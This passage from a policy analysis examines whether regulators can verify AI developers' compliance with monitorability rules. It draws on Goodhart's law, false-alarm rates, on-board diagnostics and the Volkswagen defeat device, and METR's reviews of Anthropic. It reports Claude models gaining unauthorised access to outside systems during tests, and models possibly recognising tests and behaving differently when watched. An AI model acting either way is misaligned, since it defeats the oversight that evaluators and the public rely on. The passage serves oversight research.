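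Developers also report their own test results, but Ansari found that none of the providers signed them cryptographically, so readers have to trust the company. None offered customers access to activations either. An auditor who needs activations depends on a special arrangement with the developer, which an access rule would make compulsory.

Ansari counts chain-of-thought monitoring among fifteen mechanisms that are already deployable, meaning only that a commercial product exists. Ansari rates this monitoring as adequate against two of twelve combinations of adversary and skill (such as a dishonest company with a state's resources), partly adequate against five and inadequate against five. These ratings involve judgement, and some will soon be out of date. In September Ansari put proofs like FlashProve's in a category that usually needs five to ten years of research, but Anthropic published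 a working prototype two months later.

An auditor can easily report whether a company gave access, but it is harder to tell whether the company handed over everything relevant. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) lists what information an automated compliance checker would need, and the same requirements apply to human examiners. The information must cover everything relevant to the rule, be up to date, and be verifiable when it comes from someone the examiner has no reason to trust. The paper describes verifying such information without direct access to the system as an open problem.

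Training choices are the hardest to check. An examiner cannot tell from a finished model whether the program that graded its answers also saw its chain of thought, and would have to look at the training code, the logs and samples of the graded text. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says it did so "quite a lot". The public learned of this because Anthropic chose to disclose it. To check a company that had not, an examiner would need complete records, and probably interviews with the staff who kept them.

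### When developers train towards a measure

Even an examiner with full access to a model needs a meaningful measure of compliance. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people treat it as a target.

Suppose a law requires a model's circuits for 20 listed tasks to average no more than 15 parts. Before the developer trains the model to meet the rule, its circuits average 40 parts for the listed tasks and about 40 for everything else, so the listed tasks are representative of the whole model. The developer then adjusts the training until the circuits for the listed tasks average 12 parts. If the other circuits still average 40, the model passes but is hardly any easier to inspect.

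A developer can pass a monitorability test without cheating even if its model falls below the standard. Suppose a developer tries ten training methods, each of which produces a model with a true monitorability score of 0.75, and the pass mark is 0.80. If random error in the test has a standard deviation of 0.04, the highest of the ten scores will average about 0.81, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring model in good faith can pass.

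Chip makers also worked towards a target, fault coverage, which is the share of possible faults that their tests can detect. It stayed useful partly because where dust lands on a wafer doesn't depend on which parts the tests cover. Training an AI model, by contrast, may improve its score in a way that nobody intended.

The most common remedy is a held-out test, in which the examiner keeps some tasks secret and tests the finished model on them. In the example with ten methods, the chosen model would score about 0.75 on average on a fresh test and would usually fail. In the circuit example, the examiner would find the larger circuits. But this works only if the tasks stay secret. HCAST is a set of tests from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that about 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, which have almost certainly entered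 models' training data. Repeated attempts also make a secret test less reliable, because a developer who submits ten models and keeps the best one has selected for the secret tasks as well. The examiner would have to limit attempts and keep writing new tasks.

Another remedy is to let the examiner choose tasks after the developer has finished training. This makes it harder to prepare for the test, and the examiner can follow up anything that looks odd. But the results are difficult to compare between models or between years, and a company that fails can argue that its examiner was harsher than its rival's, which is awkward if the law penalizes failure.

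Examiners can also use several measures at once, such as the size of circuits, a monitor's success rate and how well a person who has studied the model can predict its mistakes. A model that does well on all of them is more likely to be readable than one that does well on only one. This helps less if the measures share a weakness. For example, three scores that depend on the same AI monitor may all miss what that monitor misses. The law would also have to specify how to judge a model when the measures disagree.

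### How rare faults produce false alarms

A good test can still give mostly wrong answers if the faults it looks for are rare. Suppose that 1 behaviour in 1,000 is faulty, and that a tool catches 95% of faulty behaviours but also flags 2% of sound ones. Among 100,000 behaviours, 100 are faulty and the tool flags 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 sound ones, or 1,998. The share of flags that are real is

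95 / (95 + 1,998) = 4.5%

so an examiner who investigates every flag will find nothing wrong in more than 95% of cases.

On the scale that OpenAI used for Astra, the same tool would score 0.93 (0.95 × 0.98), well above the pass mark of 0.80 in the draft threshold rule. An examiner's workload depends on how common the fault is, which this scale does not take into account.

Reducing false flags helps far more than catching the last few faults. If the tool flagged only 0.1% of sound behaviours, about half its flags would be real, and at 0.01% about nine in ten would be. If a second, independent tool with the same error rates checked the 2,093 flags, it would keep about 90 real ones and 40 false ones, so 69% would be real. In practice, two tools often make the same mistakes, so the second would help less.

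Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems while taking cybersecurity tests. Their instructions said they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's 2026 search of about 481 million transcripts for further cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents that the company already knew about, and no others as serious.

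The first scan searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so a flagged transcript did not necessarily involve wrongdoing. Narrowing 9.2 million transcripts to four incidents would take one person about 77 years of full-time work at a minute per transcript, so the company relied on an AI model and would have missed any incident the model missed.

An earlier and much smaller search had missed one of the four incidents. It covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found another set that should have been included, and it contained the fourth incident. A company can therefore fail to give an examiner relevant evidence because it does not know the evidence exists. Preparing for an outside check also helped staff find the missing set.

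In 1982, GAO found that frequent false alarms from built-in tests wasted military repair crews' time. The figures for AI models suggest that a flag should start an investigation but not count as a breach by itself. A rule that blocked release whenever a tool flagged something would block almost every model.

### On-board diagnostics and the Volkswagen case

Cars are probably the best precedent for a law that makes companies build in a means of inspection. California's air-pollution regulator, the Air Resources Board, adopted its first rule requiring on-board diagnostics in 1985. From the 1988 model year, new cars in California needed a system that monitored a few of the parts controlling emissions and turned on a warning light when one failed. Each carmaker could use its own connector and fault codes.

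The board adopted a stricter rule, OBD II, in 1989. Carmakers phased it in from the 1994 model year, and by 1996 it applied to all new cars and light trucks. The system had to monitor nearly every part that could affect emissions. For many of the main parts, the light had to come on before a fault raised emissions above about one and a half times the legal limit. The rule also required a standard connector and standard codes, so any mechanic could read the codes with the same cheap device. In 1990 Congress ordered a national requirement, which also covered new cars from 1996.

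The requirement changed how states inspect cars. An inspector can plug a reader into the port and see whether the car has detected a fault, often without measuring the exhaust. Since 2015, California has inspected most petrol cars from the 2000 model year onwards this way. Drivers also learn about many faults long before an inspection is due.

This success supports premise 5, since a government imposed a design requirement on a complicated product and inspectors could check compliance. But the regulator had advantages that AI examiners lack. It knew which parts controlled emissions and what each one did, and it could tie the warning light to a physical quantity that anyone with the right equipment could measure. The regulator also had to check the diagnostics themselves. In 1999 the US government sued Toyota, alleging that the systems in 2.2 million cars did not check for fuel vapour leaks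 often enough. Toyota settled in 2003. California's rules now also require cars to record how often the main checks run.

On-board diagnostics did not expose Volkswagen's emissions fraud, because they look for parts that have failed and Volkswagen's parts were working as programmed. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015. It ran the emission controls fully during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

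The fraud came to light because engineers at West Virginia University measured cars' emissions while driving them on public roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the study, and the engineers published their results in 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars to update their software. The California regulator tested them again in 2015, both on the road and in a laboratory, using its own laboratory test cycle, which repeated part of the official one. Emissions were still too high. California and the EPA then made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted what it had done. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in US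 criminal and civil penalties.

In the Volkswagen case, it helped that the examiner designed its own test, and the same might help with AI models. Regulators could also impose a large penalty because they could measure the result, whereas the Army could not measure the results of its contractors' diagnostics. The power to refuse approval mattered too, since Volkswagen had spent more than a year offering other explanations.

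AI models can also behave differently under test, as the signs of test recognition in Claude's activations suggest. METR (2026) raised this as a weakness of Anthropic's alignment assessments in a March review, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, and researchers later found the relevant code in the cars' engine computers. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, leaving no line of code for an investigator to find. The equivalent of driving the car on the road would be examining records of a model's real work, which normally only the company and its customers have.

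### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outside examiner can check when a company cooperates. In its August report, Anthropic argued that the models it had in July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend. One of its main claims was that the models were unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly.

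Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during the publication process.

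Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not overturn the conclusion about overall risk, which rested mainly on what the models could not do, but someone who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring. This is good evidence for an access rule. It also shows the risk of relying on disclosure alone, because a company can publish a long and mostly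 candid report and still leave out what an examiner would find most troubling.

The result also suggests that an examiner's agreement may not last. If METR was confident mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, its confidence will shrink as models improve, unless the evidence about safeguards and alignment gets better. Inspectable models might supply some of that evidence, but nobody has tried this with a leading model.

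Reviewers of documents can also catch plain errors. METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that its models might automate research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. It agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and said that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

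METR had much more access for two studies it published on 5 November 2026 about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also differed in how precisely they described AI's effect on the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in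 the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure but gave readers little idea how close the estimate was to two.

METR had more access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It was also considerably uncertain, because much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on questions METR itself was unsure about.

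On 15 October, three weeks before these studies came out, Anthropic announced wider access for METR. It said that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Amodei had promised such access in September and compared it to regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

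Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline an audit. The criticism of METR's authority is fair, because a bank cannot withdraw its supervisor's access. But METR has published conclusions that were unwelcome to Anthropic, so its work is not worthless. A law could give examiners a right of access and set rules on independence, but it could not quickly produce enough people with the necessary skills.

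### Models a requirement might not reach

Three of the four draft rules in the previous section apply when a company releases a model. But a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. When Anthropic compiled its August report, only its own staff could use its most capable model overall. Such a model may write code and do research inside the company, so a hidden fault could do serious damage before any release-based rule applied.

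Existing duties on the internal use of AI systems are unclear. Ansari cites research concluding that the EU's AI Act covers systems used internally, with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what this means in practice for models in use. Company policies may not settle the matter either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that Anthropic's framework for complying with frontier-AI law contains nothing binding on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

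Outsiders can examine internal models if companies agree. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally. To cover internal models, a legal duty would have to begin during training or when a company starts using a model, and examiners would need a way to learn that the model existed. Company records and whistleblowers are the obvious sources, since outsiders can't test an unreleased model on their own.

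Anyone can check the architecture of a model with downloadable weights and record its activations, so a design rule is easy to check for the version the developer publishes. But other people can train that version further. Ansari concludes that this can remove safeguards built into the model, although controls on the platform that runs it may survive. Further training could also make the model's reasoning less readable without changing its architecture. An examiner's certificate would apply only to the original file, and no regulator could examine every altered copy. Published weights also come without most of the training records, so rules about training would be no easier to check than for a closed model.

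The country that makes the rule would have leverage over foreign developers that want to sell there. California could put pressure on Volkswagen without sending inspectors to Germany, because it had the power to keep the company's new diesels off the market. A country with a large market could similarly make access to code and records a condition of selling AI services there. Some developers might withdraw instead, and if they publish their weights, people in that country could still download the models.

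A government has much less influence over a foreign developer that sells nothing in its territory, and least of all over one that works for another state. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models. Cryptographic proofs could help two governments verify an agreement about the models each had declared, but a proof about a declared model provides no information about undeclared ones. To check for undeclared models, the governments would need other evidence, such as inspections of data centres, and each would have to let the other's inspectors in.
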